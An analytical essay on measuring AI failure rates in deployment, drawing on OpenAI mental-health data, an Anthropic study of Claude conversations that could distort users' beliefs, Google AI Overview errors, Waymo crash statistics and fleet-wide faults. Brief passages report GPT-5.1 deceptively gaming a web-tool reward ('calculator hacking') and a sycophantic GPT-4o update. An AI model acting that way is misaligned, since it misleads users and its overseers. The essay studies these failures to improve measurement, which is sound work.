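In October 2025, OpenAI reported that in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, these rates amount to 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

These rates measure distress among users, not how often ChatGPT handled it badly. They also depend on whether users or messages are counted. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users but 0.01% of messages. At 26 messages per user per week, that is nearly four such messages a week for each affected user. If ChatGPT's bad replies follow the same pattern, a small number of people will each receive several of them.

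OpenAI did not publish an absolute rate of bad replies in live use, but it did publish how far the rate fell after an update to GPT-5. For the same topics, it gave the old and new models' scores on tests made of hard conversations, which allows a comparison:

| Topic | Failures on the hard test, old and new model | Reduction on the test | Reduction in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% and 8% | 89% | 65% |
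| Self-harm and suicide | 23% and 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% and 3% | 94% | about 80% |

A developer who forecast the live improvement from the test results would have been about right for self-harm. For psychosis and mania, the forecast would have been that 11 of every 100 earlier failures would remain, but 35 did. For emotional reliance, it would have been six, but about 20 remained. The model did improve in live use, as the tests indicated, but for two of the three topics about three times as many failures remained as the test results implied.

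The comparison is rough because the reduction for self-harm in live use includes the effect of other safeguards OpenAI introduced around the same time, and nobody had registered a forecast. What counts as a failure is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

### A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to disempower users, meaning to lead them to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. The most common severe form was potential distortion of the user's view of reality, which occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

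The sample is large and its size is known, so the rate precisely measures how often the automated system flagged a conversation. It measures only potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. The rate is also per conversation, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's rates per reply or per message.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at a different source, conversations that users chose to submit with feedback, and found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise could mean that Claude's behaviour had changed or that different people were sending feedback, and the researchers don't claim to know which.

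### Multiplying a benchmark by five trillion searches

Google shows AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes a test by the startup Oumi. Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, and found that 85% of the answers were right in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model. The article applies the 9% error rate to Google's 5 trillion searches a year and estimates tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.

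Other outlets got different totals from the same test:

- TechSpot gives 57 million wrong answers an hour, which is 10% of all searches, or 500 billion a year.
- Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gives up to 225 billion a year, which is 9% of half the searches.

The difference comes almost entirely from how many searches are assumed to show an AI Overview. The sampling error is small by comparison, since with 4,326 questions the 95% interval around the 9% runs from about 8% to 10%.

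The calculation also assumes that Overviews are wrong as often on real searches as on SimpleQA. A Google spokesperson objected that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google" and that the benchmark contains wrong answers. The first objection is strong, because many people search for a shop or a website rather than for the year in which a cellist entered a hall of fame. But it doesn't show that the true error rate is lower. Overviews may do worse on questions about last week's news, and only a random sample of real searches could show how often they are wrong. If half of searches show an Overview and 3% of those Overviews are wrong, there are still 75 billion wrong answers a year.

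Oumi's grader was another AI model, so its mistakes also affect the count. The trend depends on what counts as a failure. The share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9%, but over the same months, the share of correct answers whose linked sources didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. If those unsupported answers also count as failures, the failure rate rose from 46% to 60%.

The hourly total is therefore an extrapolation, and there is no count of errors in live use to check it against. Google could check the total by grading a random sample of the Overviews it shows users.

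### Driverless cars and 270 million miles

Failure rates in deployment are better documented for driverless cars than for chatbots, because operators know how far their cars have driven and an injury crash is hard to miss. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a test would need. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car does at least as well takes 275 million miles without a death, or 3.9 million without an injury. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion.

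Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. The evidence has instead come from deployment. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026).

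Ten years after RAND's calculation, Waymo has driven far enough to measure injuries well, but barely far enough to draw any conclusions about deaths. At RAND's average rates, 270 million miles of human driving would result in about 208 injuries, and 82% fewer would be 37. Waymo uses a different benchmark, so these counts only indicate the scale, but they are large enough for a useful estimate. Human driving over the same distance would result in only about three deaths. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of the 275 million miles RAND requires, and one death would raise that requirement to about 435 million.

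Waymo's comparison is with human drivers, so it doesn't test a forecast from before release. Judged by the three conditions, the evidence looks like this:

| Evidence | Forecast made first | Known number of uses | Same definition of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 forecasts, Williams and colleagues | Yes, blind to the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Old public chats, Sheahan and Carroll | No, in hindsight | Yes | Yes |
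| Mental health replies, OpenAI | No | Only relative changes given | Partly |
| Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues | No | Yes | One measurement only |
| AI Overviews | Yes, but no live count | No | No |
| Waymo's injury crashes | No, a human benchmark | Yes | Mostly |

### Why reported incidents undercount failures

When nobody has measured the failure rate in deployment, people often count the incidents that users or journalists report. The number of reports is the number of failures multiplied by the chance that someone notices a failure and the chance that they then report it. If users notice one failure in 50 and report one in 20 of those, 1,000 failures produce one report. If a news story then doubles the share of noticed failures that people report, the number of reports doubles even though the system hasn't changed.

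Many failures are hard to notice. A person who asks Google when Bob Marley's house became a museum, and gets 1987 instead of 1986, has no reason to suspect a mistake. Users also don't always object to bad replies. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. A developer who searched complaints for this failure would find few cases, and training on the ratings might make it more common.

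Dividing the number of entries in an incident database by the number of uses does not give a meaningful failure rate, because one entry can cover any number of failures. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026) is one entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, so it counts the same as an entry about one person or one crash. Such databases can still show what kinds of failure exist.

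Developers can look for failures directly instead of relying on people to report them. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, has a reasoning model read users' responses in real conversations to identify when the assistant has done something wrong. This method depends on users' reactions, so it is likely to miss failures that users don't notice or that they like.

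Even a good official count misses failures that fall outside its definition. In November 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around the highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. If so, a record of injury crashes alone would not include the episode.

### One fault in every car

California responded by barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, though its cars kept driving in cities. Nobody was injured, but mistakes by several cars at one closure may justify a stronger response than the same number scattered over a year. If one car mishandles a closure, others with the same software probably will too, until engineers change the software or somebody blocks the road. An average rate per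 mile can't distinguish the two patterns. Waymo can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still have a fault that affects its whole fleet at once.

Language models also have shared faults. According to OpenAI's December 2025 post on calculator hacking, which Jayjader quotes on a web forum, the behaviour began when a training bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool. It accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deception in live use. A single bug could have this effect because millions of people were using the same model.

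Faults like this make a constant failure rate a poor forecast of daily failures, even if the average is right. Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day and normally fails on one in a million, or 1,000 a day. On one day in 100, on average, a faulty update makes failures 100 times as common until engineers withdraw it the next morning. The long-run average is then 1,990 failures a day. If failures were independent at that rate, nearly every day would have between 1,900 and 2,080. Instead, 99 days out of 100 have about 1,000, and the other has about 100,000.

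A developer who watched the service for a month would have a 74% chance of seeing no bad day. In that case, the measured rate would be one in a million, with a very small margin of error because it would be based on 30,000 failures, but it would predict only half of the next year's failures.

More queries don't solve this, because the chance of a faulty update has to be estimated from the number of updates. After 20 updates in a row that caused no serious fault, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next update causes one is 14%, whether the service has answered a thousand queries in that time or a trillion. Even that bound assumes that the next update is similar to the last 20.

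Developers can limit the damage by releasing an update to a few users first. If the faulty version in the example gives 1% of the answers, it produces about 1,000 failures on its first day instead of the usual ten, and developers will notice if they are counting that kind of failure. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update this way but wasn't measuring sycophancy.
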